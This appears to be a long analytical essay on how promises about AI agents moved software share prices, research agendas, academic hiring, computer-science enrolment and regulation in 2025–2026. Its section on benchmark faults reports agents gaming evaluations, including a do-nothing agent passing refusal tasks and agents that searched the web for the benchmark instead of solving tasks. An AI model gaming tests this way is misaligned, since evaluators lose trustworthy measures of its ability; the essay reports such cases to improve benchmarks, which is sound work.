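The plugins were modest. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) describes them as sets of files for a trial version of Cowork that ran only on Macs. Anthropic had released no new model with them, so Claude could do roughly the same things on 3 February as a week earlier. Anthropic also described them mildly, as "especially powerful for tailoring Claude to specific job functions" (Kawa, *Claude Cowork’s plug-ins the newest reason for software stocks to crater*). Investors worked out for themselves what this might mean for companies that sell software for those jobs. But they were reacting to more than a promise, because anyone with access to Cowork could try the plugins, and the plugins showed that Anthropic wanted lawyers and sales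 teams as customers.

### Why subscriptions looked exposed

Most business-software companies charge per user, or "seat". If a firm pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 employees, the software costs $1.2 million a year. If agents let the firm manage with 700 employees, the bill falls to $840,000, even if the firm relies on the software as much as before. Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy AlixPartners that up to $500 billion of software revenue could be at risk "over time". The estimate gives only an upper limit and no date, so it is as hard to disprove as Gartner's.

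Customers might also build their own software. Cursor's head of developer education wrote in December 2025 that the company had replaced Sanity, a content-management product, with software it built itself, saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Sanity replied that its product also helped people work together, which Cursor's version couldn't easily copy. An agent that can operate any program also makes it easier to switch suppliers, because employees don't have to learn new menus.

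Some products are much harder to replace than others. Dubach distinguishes systems that hold a company's accounts or other essential records from tools whose main value is a convenient interface. Few finance directors would let an agent rebuild the general ledger, but a firm can change its tool for drafting marketing copy in an afternoon.

Share prices can fall a long way before any customer leaves, because they depend on profits many years ahead. A standard formula for the value of a company whose payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate is

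V = C / (r − g)

where C is next year's payment, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the growth rate. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the company is worth 25 times C. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth 20 times C, a fall of 20%, though nothing has happened to its sales.

The investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that it was too early to see revenue erode but that investors were pricing in the risk. He found that shares in software companies growing by more than 20% a year had risen, while shares in slower-growing ones had fallen. This fits a fear that agents would replace mature products, although investors have often sold shares in slow-growing companies even when agents were not a concern.

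### How much did investors lose?

Published estimates run from $285 billion to $2 trillion, mainly because they cover different days.

| Loss | Shares covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software alone, or software, financial services and asset management | A day or two around 3 February |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | Six trading days to early February |
| About $1 trillion | The same index | 28 January to about 10 February |
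| About $2 trillion | Software companies | Apparently from a peak in September 2025 to early February |

Sources disagree about what even the smallest figure, $285 billion, covers. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* attributes it to the software index on 3 February, whereas the newsletter Memorandum says it also covers financial services and asset managers. Law Gazette attributes it to Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal-technology companies over five trading days. That can't be right, because even a 30% fall would amount to $285 billion only if those companies had been worth $950 billion beforehand, many times their actual value.

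ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gives the $830 billion figure, citing Reuters, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) gives the $1 trillion figure. Both totals appear to include losses from 29 January, the day before the plugins came out. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% that day after it reported its results, and the company lost roughly $357 billion in market value, more than two-fifths of the $830 billion. Dubach's $2 trillion seems to include losses since September, before Cowork existed.

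The fall reduced the value of shareholders' holdings but took no cash from the software companies. Shareholders who sold passed the risk to the buyers. A low share price hurts a company that pays staff in shares or uses them to buy other firms, but the company can still do business as before.

### How an event study works

Researchers use event studies to separate the effect of one announcement from the market's general movement. They first estimate how a share usually behaves, then calculate how far it departed from that on the day:

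AR = R − (α + βR_m)

R is the share's actual return, R_m is the market's return, α (alpha) is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β (beta) is how strongly the share moves with the market. The part in brackets is the return expected without the news. AR, the abnormal return, is the difference between the actual and expected returns. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) estimates alpha and beta from a period that ends about 20 trading days before the event, so that early rumours don't distort them.

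Thomson Reuters shares did fall 16% on 3 February, but the other numbers in this example are invented. If alpha is 0.02%, beta is 0.8 and the market fell 1%, the expected return is 0.02% − 0.8%, or −0.78%. The abnormal return is then −15.22%. Even with a beta of 2 and a market fall of 2%, the abnormal return would be about −12%, so the wider market can't explain much of the drop.

The adjustment matters more for the software index, which fell only 4%. With an invented beta of 1.2, an alpha of zero and the same 1% market fall, the abnormal return is −2.8%, so the adjustment removes nearly a third of the apparent effect.

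Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, in case news leaked early or investors reacted slowly. Choosing the days is awkward for the plugins, which came out on a Friday, two trading days before the steep fall. A window covering only the release day and the next trading day would exclude the fall. A window from the day before the release to 3 February would include it, but would also include Microsoft's drop.

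Gong's own study covers late February, after Anthropic promoted its agents' ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Eight companies that earn money maintaining old systems, including IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.4% over the three days centred on 24 February. The figure for 24 and 25 February alone was −0.9%, so nearly all the fall came on the 23rd. Gong treats press coverage that day as part of the same news. He measured returns against a benchmark of seven software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, so the results show that the eight companies did worse than other technology companies, but not how much announcements about agents hurt software as a whole.

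*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, which found that companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally underperformed around the plugins' launch. Comparing companies on the same days rules out news that affects them all equally as an explanation, but not bad news about software in particular.

Looking at many announcements reduces the risk of mistaking one day's coincidence for an effect. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows did better than others around major model releases. But those releases brought new capabilities, so the finding is little evidence of what an announcement can do alone.

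### What else was happening

Kawa called the plugins only the latest in a series of reasons to sell software shares, after slower growth in Microsoft's cloud business and the launch of Cowork itself. Many companies were also reporting results in those weeks. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February, so the plugins can't be the only cause of falls after that date. Some companies' shares had been falling for much longer. Atlassian, which makes project-planning software, had lost 70% of its share price in a year.

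People were also using agents much more. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. Responses in which a model used an outside tool accounted for 21.5% of the text processed in December 2025, 29.5% in January and 44.8% in February. An investor who noticed this growth would have had a good reason to sell software shares even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

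Some of the selling had little to do with opinions about agents. Dubach cites JP Morgan analysts who described funds selling whole baskets of shares and cutting their positions automatically. He also reports that hedge funds had made $24 billion by betting against the sector. Such sales can greatly amplify a small market reaction.

The best evidence that announcements mattered is which shares fell and when. Legal publishers' shares fell after the announcement of a legal plugin, and security companies' shares fell after that of a security tool. On 24 February, software shares rose on news of partnerships. Fintool (2026) quotes the analyst Adam Crisafulli, who thought that Anthropic was now emphasising "PARTNERSHIPS, not displacement". Microsoft's results can't explain this pattern. The announcements probably explain much of the difference in share movements between companies, but less of the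 sector's overall decline.

### A story from 2028

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It is a fictional report dated June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with agents and spend the savings on more agents. The workers who lose their jobs stop spending, which hurts other companies, and US unemployment passes 10%. Citrini and Shah presented it as a scenario, not a prediction.

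Shares in several companies it mentioned, including DoorDash and American Express, fell the next day, and press reports blamed the story. If the reports were right, this is a clearer example than the plugins of expectations moving share prices, because a story set in 2028 is not evidence of what agents can do in 2026. Some investors may have sold only because they expected other readers to panic.

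Most of the fall in Gong's study also happened on this day. IBM dropped 13%, which the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* attributes to "vague worries" about AI, but nobody can say how much of the drop came from Citrini and how much from COBOL. DoorDash's fall is better evidence of Citrini's effect, because a food-delivery company has no COBOL business to lose. But one day's fall in a few shares is a small sample, and some of it may reflect the wider market.

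### Can AI be both useless and unstoppable?

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought investors were contradicting themselves. As Dubach reports his argument, they were selling shares in cloud companies because spending on AI might earn too little, and shares in software companies because AI would be so useful that it made their products obsolete. If agents replaced business software on a large scale, the data centres that run them ought to be very profitable.

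Different investors can hold the two views. If a pessimist about AI sells Amazon and an optimist sells Salesforce, both prices fall. Many hedge funds did make a consistent bet, holding more chip shares than usual and fewer software shares, according to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times article published in Arabic.

Even a single investor can reasonably fear both that agents will replace much business software and that AI will disappoint, although the two can't both happen. Suppose she gives each a 30% chance. If a software share is worth $100 to her normally but $40 if agents replace much business software, she will pay 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $40, or $82. She will also pay $82 for a cloud share that would drop from $100 to $40 if AI disappoints, so each fear lowers a share's price by 18%.

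Arya's argument also assumes that whoever destroys the software companies gets their profits. If competition makes agents very cheap, customers could stop paying for software while data centre owners earn little. So the falls in both sectors don't show that the market was irrational, though they may still have been too large.

### What happened to the software companies

The rebound in late February didn't last. Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that the S&P 500 software and services index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its late-January level. It began to recover in late June, and on 6 October it was up 5% for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's earnings growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%. Technology shares fell again in November, but this time chip makers' shares fell most. Late that month,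 the software index was slightly down for the year and ahead of the chip index.

Selling may have been reasonable despite the recovery, since a 30% risk is worth worrying about even if the disaster never comes. The recovery was also uneven. By late November Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30% since the start of the year, and Intuit had lost 58%. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89%, as investors came to see AI-driven hacking as a reason to buy security software. In February investors had sold shares in security companies because they expected AI's ability to find vulnerabilities to reduce demand for their products, but it increased demand.

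Customers have mostly kept buying software. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found in *The Customer Is the Builder* that purchased software had gained a larger share of US investment. But 32% of respondents to a survey of organisations said they had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents could build what they needed. One skipped purchase may be trivial for a company that rents a hundred products, and the survey doesn't establish how much money was involved or whether the home-made tools worked. It does suggest that investors had identified a real threat and perhaps misjudged its speed.

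Salesforce's revenue for the three months to October was a record $11.6 billion, up 13% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). That included $470 million from Informatica, a company it had bought. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by about 8%. The business was still growing, though slowly for a company whose chief executive promised a digital labour revolution.

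The fear has had a smaller effect than one might expect on how software companies charge. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of published prices, found companies charging for results, such as a resolved complaint, only in customer service. It predicts that most established companies will keep their subscriptions and add a charge for AI use. Salesforce was already publishing outcome-based prices for Agentforce in April 2025, nine months before the sell-off, so the sell-off can't have prompted them.

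Software companies have been quicker to form partnerships with AI developers, and Jose partly credits these partnerships for the recovery. Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told shareholders in February that he saw a "great partnership opportunity" in tools like Cowork. Partnerships may help software companies keep customers, but they also make those companies depend on a supplier that could become a rival. Some partnerships were probably under way before February, since companies rarely connect their products in three weeks.

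The sell-off may have affected start-ups more directly. Dubach quotes an investor who said that a founder with a traditional SaaS company would no longer even get to pitch to a venture capital fund. That would be an actual shift in investment, but one investor's remark is weak evidence for it.

Salesforce has also stopped telling investors how much revenue Agentforce brings in. Faisal (2026) noticed in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that the December results left out this figure, which the company had published in each of the previous four quarters. The last published figure was more than $1.5 billion a year, about 3% of the company's expected annual revenue, and still rising. Salesforce now reports how many tasks its agents complete, which was 7.2 billion in the latest quarter, up from 4 billion. Its shares fell more than 10% after the results, apparently because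 of a weak sales forecast. Investors can't work out from the task count whether agents are replacing the money that Salesforce might lose on seats, because the count can rise while the price of each task falls.

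## What researchers study and where they work

Researchers respond to promises more slowly than investors do. A fund manager can sell shares within minutes of an announcement, but a doctoral student who chooses to work on agents will probably still be working on them four years later, whether or not the promise has come true.

### How a promise becomes a research topic

Industry promises influence research most directly through money. In December 2024 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI companies Databricks and Perplexity, offered $1 million for the first freely available model that could fix 90% of a set of real software bugs. The organisers collected the bugs after the entry deadline, so nobody could have trained a model on the answers. The first winner, announced in July 2025, fixed 7.5% of the bugs and received $50,000. The prize turned a broad promise into a numerical target that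 other people could work towards, as in van Lente's cycle.

Companies also control access to models and computing power. Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton spent about $40,000 running agents for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), roughly what an American doctoral student lives on for a year. Few academics can often spend that much, so free access is valuable. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who is unusually open about his arrangements, discloses in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but has never paid him. Such access lets academics test claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. It also gives them a reason to study whatever the company is about to release, and perhaps to soften their criticism of it.

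Benchmarks influence what researchers choose to study. Once a field accepts a benchmark, a higher score is the easiest kind of progress to explain to a journal or conference, and a student who makes agents easier to supervise but no more accurate has no higher score to report. AI companies influence which benchmarks matter by quoting some scores and not others when they release a model. They sometimes fund benchmarks too. The research group Epoch AI apologised in January 2025 for not disclosing at first that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*.

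Conferences then make a topic respectable by accepting papers on it. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) found that coding agents were once a topic for software engineers, but papers on them now appear regularly at the main machine learning and natural language processing conferences. Young researchers need papers at these conferences to get jobs, and many of the best-paid jobs are at the companies that made the promises about agents.

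### Counting the papers

Literature reviews give the most careful counts of research on agents because someone reads each paper to check that it belongs. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) covers peer-reviewed studies of coding agents in five databases. *AI Agentic Programming* (2025) covers much the same field and narrowed 7,700 search results to 152 papers. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) has a much narrower subject, AI assistants whose actions affect people other than the user, but it counts papers up to September 2026.

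| Review | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* | 0 | 11 | 42 | 21 by June | Not covered |
| *AI Agentic Programming* (calculated from percentages) | 8 | 33 | 81 | 30 in part of the year | Not covered |
| *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* | Not covered | 2 | 3 | 15 | 38 by September |

Research on coding agents grew two- to fourfold from 2023 to 2024. The most famous promises came too late to have caused much of that growth. Benioff launched Agentforce in September 2024, and Altman wrote about agents joining the workforce in January 2025, when most of the 2024 papers were already finished. A likelier cause is that OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks anyone could download free programs, such as AutoGPT, that ran it in a loop with tools. These early agents mostly failed,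 but their failures were interesting, and a graduate student could try to fix them.

The 21 peer-reviewed studies from the first half of 2025 exactly match the pace of 2024. Growth may have stalled, though databases often add papers months late. Writing outside journals and conferences, much of it on blogs, kept growing, from six items in 2024 to 34 in the first nine months of 2025, according to the same review. One would expect the promises to have had an effect in that period, and blog posts are quicker to write than papers.

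### More work, or a new name for it?

The number of papers using a term can grow just because the term becomes more popular. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) counted papers in OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, that use the term "agentic AI". It cautions that the term came into wide use only in late 2023, so the search misses earlier work on the same subject under other names. As a check, it also searched for "LLM agent" and for "autonomous agent" together with "LLM", and found a broadly similar trend.

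The number of papers found by a search for "agent" can rise because researchers publish more on the subject or because more of them use the word. As an invented example, suppose researchers published 100 papers on tool-using models in 2022 and called the models agents in 10 of them, then published 300 in 2025 and called the models agents in 240. The search would show 24-fold growth, of which a factor of three would come from extra research and a factor of eight from wider use of the word. Separating the two effects in real data would require reading papers that don't use the word.

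This problem affects the reviews less, since *AI Agentic Programming* found about eight relevant papers from 2022, before the current vocabulary had settled. The growth in papers that the reviews show is therefore probably mostly real, at least in programming, where agents were also improving quickly. A count based only on the phrase "agentic AI" is much less reliable.

Another difficulty since 2025 is that agents help to write papers. The preprint site arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and from October it limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin and machine-written papers. Growth in the number of papers about agents may partly reflect agents' ability to produce papers, so the share of all papers that are about agents is now a better guide than the number.

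*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes an earlier wave of enthusiasm in the 1990s, when computer scientists proposed software agents as personal assistants for people overwhelmed by the World Wide Web. By 1997, two computer scientists from that wave had published a paper called "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?"

### What was wrong with the benchmarks

*AI Agents That Matter*, a July 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, described several faults in agent research. One was that researchers reported accuracy and ignored cost, which favors agents that make more attempts. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and correct answers can be identified, five independent tries will solve it 83% of the time. On a popular set of short programming problems, the paper found that elaborate agents did no better than simple ones that retried, and one elaborate agent cost more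 than 50 times as much.

Many benchmarks also kept no test questions secret, so developers could tune their agents to the published ones. The leading agent on one web-browsing test had built-in rules for the test's websites, including one for building the address of a user's profile page. That rule would have stopped working if the site had changed its address format.

A year later Zhu and colleagues (2025) published a checklist for people who build agent benchmarks, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One of their examples is τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service clerk. In the airline version, a program scores the agent mainly by comparing the airline's booking database after the conversation with what it should contain. In some tasks the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the right result is an unchanged database.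 An agent that gives an empty reply therefore passes these tasks, just as one that understands the rules and refuses does. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than one built on GPT-4o.

This rule distorts comparisons as well as scores. Suppose an agent that does nothing passes 38 of 100 tasks, and two other agents pass those same 38 and score 50% and 62% overall. They have solved 12 and 24 of the 62 tasks that require action, so the second solved twice as many, but its score is only about a quarter higher. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the others would warn readers, and asking agents to state why they refused would fix most of the problem.

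Faults in benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software problems on which Cognition had tested Devin. OpenAI had audited problems that its models often failed and found that most had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR found the opposite error when it showed agents' solutions to the software's maintainers, who would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, often for reasons such as poor code quality.

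No single correction will make all benchmark scores accurate, so someone has to read the logs of what the agents did. When Kapoor and colleagues did this for their leaderboard, they found agents that had searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task. Reading logs is slow and brings researchers little credit, which is probably why they didn't do it for so long.

### A sociological objection

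Timaite and Castelle think the trouble starts with the word "agent". They presented *Agents without Agency* at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. AI companies talk about models with more or less agency, as though it were a property of the model itself. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and that it depends on being answerable for what one does. In their view, a model therefore can't have "increasing agency" on its own.

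To show how AI researchers came to see agency as a property of an individual system, one paper compares six influential definitions of an agent from the 1990s using a grid of criteria. Some criteria concern flexibility, meaning whether the agent can control its behaviour, plan it and anticipate how others will react. The rest concern accountability, meaning whether others can praise or blame the agent, whether it has a right to act, and whether it has obligations to others. All six definitions included control and planning. Five placed agency entirely inside the individual system and left accountability out. The exception was the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many agents and expected an agent to return a favour.

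Six definitions chosen as typical can't establish what a whole field believed, but the gap they point to is real and has commercial consequences. If an agent books the wrong flight, somebody has to pay for it, and a company that has persuaded customers that its software acts for itself can more easily argue that it shouldn't have to. Timaite and Castelle call the extreme version "agency washing", in which legal personhood for agents would let companies escape liability. Gartner's similar term, "agent washing", refers to products that are marketed as agents but aren't. Timaite and Castelle would prefer regulators to license agents for particular uses, as California has done with driverless cars.

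Timaite and Castelle's case against the idea of increasing agency is weaker. METR's time horizon has risen steeply since March 2025, and employers care about that quantity whatever it is called. Timaite and Castelle also rely on the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's point that a language model deals only with words and has almost no contact with the things they refer to. But he was discussing models without external software, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and external software is what makes a model an agent.

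The paper ends by asking whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one back. Because the idea sounds absurd, the paper all but guarantees that 2025 will not be "the year of the AI agent". That prediction was roughly right, but agents disappointed buyers that year because they kept failing at tasks, not because they couldn't exchange presents. They have since improved a great deal without gaining that ability.

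### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematicians have objected instead to the goals that AI companies choose. In June 2026 a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), they feared that researchers would chase whatever problems suited the new tools, neglect the others and end up serving AI developers. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped write the declaration, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that industry PR, repeated uncritically by the media, gives people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

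By September there was less reason to complain about hype, because AI systems were delivering results. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration accepts that AI can solve major open problems but objects to companies using those problems as a benchmark. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

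The medallists argue that solving a famous problem is no longer a good measure of progress. It used to be one because a person could hardly solve such a problem without a new idea, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until it reached textbooks and students. A company that wants the solution as a demonstration can stop once it has it. The medallists fear that "mass production" of true-or-false answers will leave nobody with the time or motive to simplify ideas and pass them on. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or enough credit to earlier work.

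Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao, the best-known signatory, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao said that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians have reason to stop telling each other about promising ideas. Nobody has yet measured how many people act on that incentive. If many do, companies will have changed how mathematicians work as well as what they work on.

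There are some good arguments for the companies' choice of goals. An unsolved problem is a better test than most benchmarks because there is no answer for a model to memorise, a computer can often check the proof, and an agent can't pass by doing nothing. Some mathematicians also share the goal. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, declined to sign partly because he thinks people range from those who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He is closer to the first group and didn't want to call its temperament wrong. He has no obvious reason to favour AI, since language models have removed much of the motivation for his own research group's work, which was to automate proofs by studying how humans find them.

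Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains one reply from inside the AI industry and one from outside it. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that learning which famous problems can be solved with computing power is itself a discovery. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. He points out that universities have counted papers for decades, so it is odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the same change in his own subject and finds it disturbing, but in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026) he still expects enormous benefits, most of which today's economists can't foresee.

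Doğan's reply is the strongest of these, because it applies with or without AI. Still, companies could keep using famous problems as tests and avoid much of the harm by crediting earlier work, publishing proper write-ups and staying away from problems a student is known to be working on. These steps take time, and a company racing its rivals to a famous result has little to spare.

### Pay and hiring

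AI researchers were leaving universities for industry long before anyone promised digital workers. Stanford's AI Index reports that about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011 and about 71% in 2022. Earlier promises also drew people into industry. In 2015 Uber, which was promising driverless taxis, hired about 40 people from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, but it sold its self-driving business five years later.

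The offers have become much larger. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums. That summer, according to press reports, Meta offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, after he turned down half as much. Deitke had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington and helped to found Vercept, a start-up that made agents.

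Such pay is easier to understand when compared with spending on data centres. Meta spent roughly $70 billion on capital projects in 2025. A researcher who made that investment 0.1% more productive would be worth $70 million in a year, slightly more than Deitke's reported pay. Promises about agents therefore probably raise salaries indirectly, by helping to justify the data centres that make small improvements so valuable. Universities have no investment of that size for a researcher to improve, so they can't match these salaries.

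Peter Steinberger, by contrast, had a working product before OpenAI hired him. Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, created OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It spread very quickly in early 2026. That February he joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, and OpenClaw passed to a foundation with OpenAI's support. Altman still used the announcement to promise that Steinberger's work would soon be central to OpenAI's products.

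Companies now recruit well beyond computer science. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and announced at about the same time that he was leaving research mathematics to join OpenAI. He didn't sign the medallists' declaration.

### Why fewer students chose computer science

Companies are bidding for a few hundred researchers, while fewer students are enrolling in computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that US enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. These figures are preliminary.

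The fall follows years of growth. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the number of students on four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025. A further 12.4% drop would leave about 181,000, about a fifth more than in 2018.

Fear of coding agents is one possible explanation. Mehran Sahami, who chairs the department at Stanford, told MarketWatch that students expect AI to write more of the code, but he also mentioned large layoffs at technology companies. The economist Jacob Light, quoted by AlgeriaTech, said only that the decline "could be related to AI" and listed several other possible causes.

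Some of those causes apply mainly to graduate students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) cites limits on federal loans for graduate study. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* mentions visa and immigration problems, and the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* reports a 4.3% fall in international graduate students across all subjects.

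Loans and visas can't explain much of the decline in undergraduate computing enrollment. Two-year colleges have few foreign students, yet they lost as large a share of their computing students as four-year colleges did. Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, and enrollment in health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so students were turning away from computing in particular rather than from college as a whole.

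Total enrolment has fallen partly because the very large classes that started around 2021 have been graduating and ordinary-sized ones are replacing them, which would happen even if the subject were as popular as before. The Computing Research Association found that the number of bachelor's degrees awarded rose by 11.9% in 2025. Some students have also moved to neighbouring subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* counts nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, in programmes that US statistics didn't list separately until 2020. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes psychology and music students taking courses in AI. Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors but is trying to hire three more professors to teach students from other subjects.

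Expectations seem to have mattered more than agents' abilities at first, because enrolment was already falling in autumn 2025, a few months before coding agents took off. Those students had made their choice around the time Amodei was predicting that AI would soon write 90% of code. But they could also see a poor job market, since advertised jobs for software developers had been falling since 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By autumn 2026, agents were good enough to worry a well-informed student even without executives' predictions. Fear of agents was probably a large cause of the undergraduate decline by then, though nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of weak hiring, which students and employers often blame on AI too.

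If a promise about agents does put students off computing, it may become more likely to come true, because employers who can't find junior programmers in 2030 will have more reason to use agents. It could also turn out to be wrong. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University, a for-profit college in Utah that teaches computing, expects falling enrolment to create a shortage of graduates and better jobs for those who remain. Reed has a financial interest in attracting students, but enrolment did recover after the dot-com crash. The outcome depends on how much work agents leave for beginners, which an 18-year-old choosing a degree has to guess four years ahead.

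## What regulators attend to

Lawmakers rely on forecasts because laws take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If lawmakers wait until a technology works before they start, their rules will come years late. Many of the forecasts they use come from the companies they regulate.

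Officials can respond to promises about agents by writing rules for agents, punishing companies that exaggerate, or leaving companies alone in the hope of large benefits. They can also ignore the promises and wait until something goes wrong. Governments have done some of each since 2024.

### Guidance written for agents

On 22 January 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched a governance framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry's press release, calls it the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework advises businesses to choose suitable tasks, limit what each agent can access, decide which steps a person must approve, test the agent, and train its users. For example, an accounts department might let an agent match invoices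 on its own but require a manager's approval before it pays a new supplier.

Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company may therefore follow the framework mainly to show later that it was careful.

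The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its own programme on AI agents on 17 February, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The programme imposes no obligations. NIST plans to help companies write standards for agents, support open-source protocols that let different makers' agents work together, and research agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know which agent is contacting it, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

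NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the "productivity promise" of agents as "enticing" and warns that unreliable agents could lead to "stunted adoption". It also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". In Bakker and Budde's terms, governments are usually selectors, who decide whether to endorse a technology. NIST acted more like an enactor, since it had accepted the promise and offered to remove obstacles to fulfilling it.

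Standards take time to develop, and in late October NIST staff were still setting out basic principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The same month, NIST and two US security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when companies train and test agents. The document gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name has lost the word "safety" and gained "Super Intelligence", a term that AI companies long used for systems they hoped to build, though a name is weak evidence of what an office does.

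The EU has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, but adds that the Commission's thinking about agents is "only preliminary". Unlike the American and Singaporean guidance, the Act is binding. Its ban on harmful manipulation and its transparency rules apply to agents. If an agent does something on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, its provider will also have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties for its maker.

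| Measure | Date | What companies have to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | January 2026 | Limit agents' powers, require human approval at important points, test agents and train users | No |
| NIST's agent initiative | February 2026 | Nothing, though companies can help write the standards | No |
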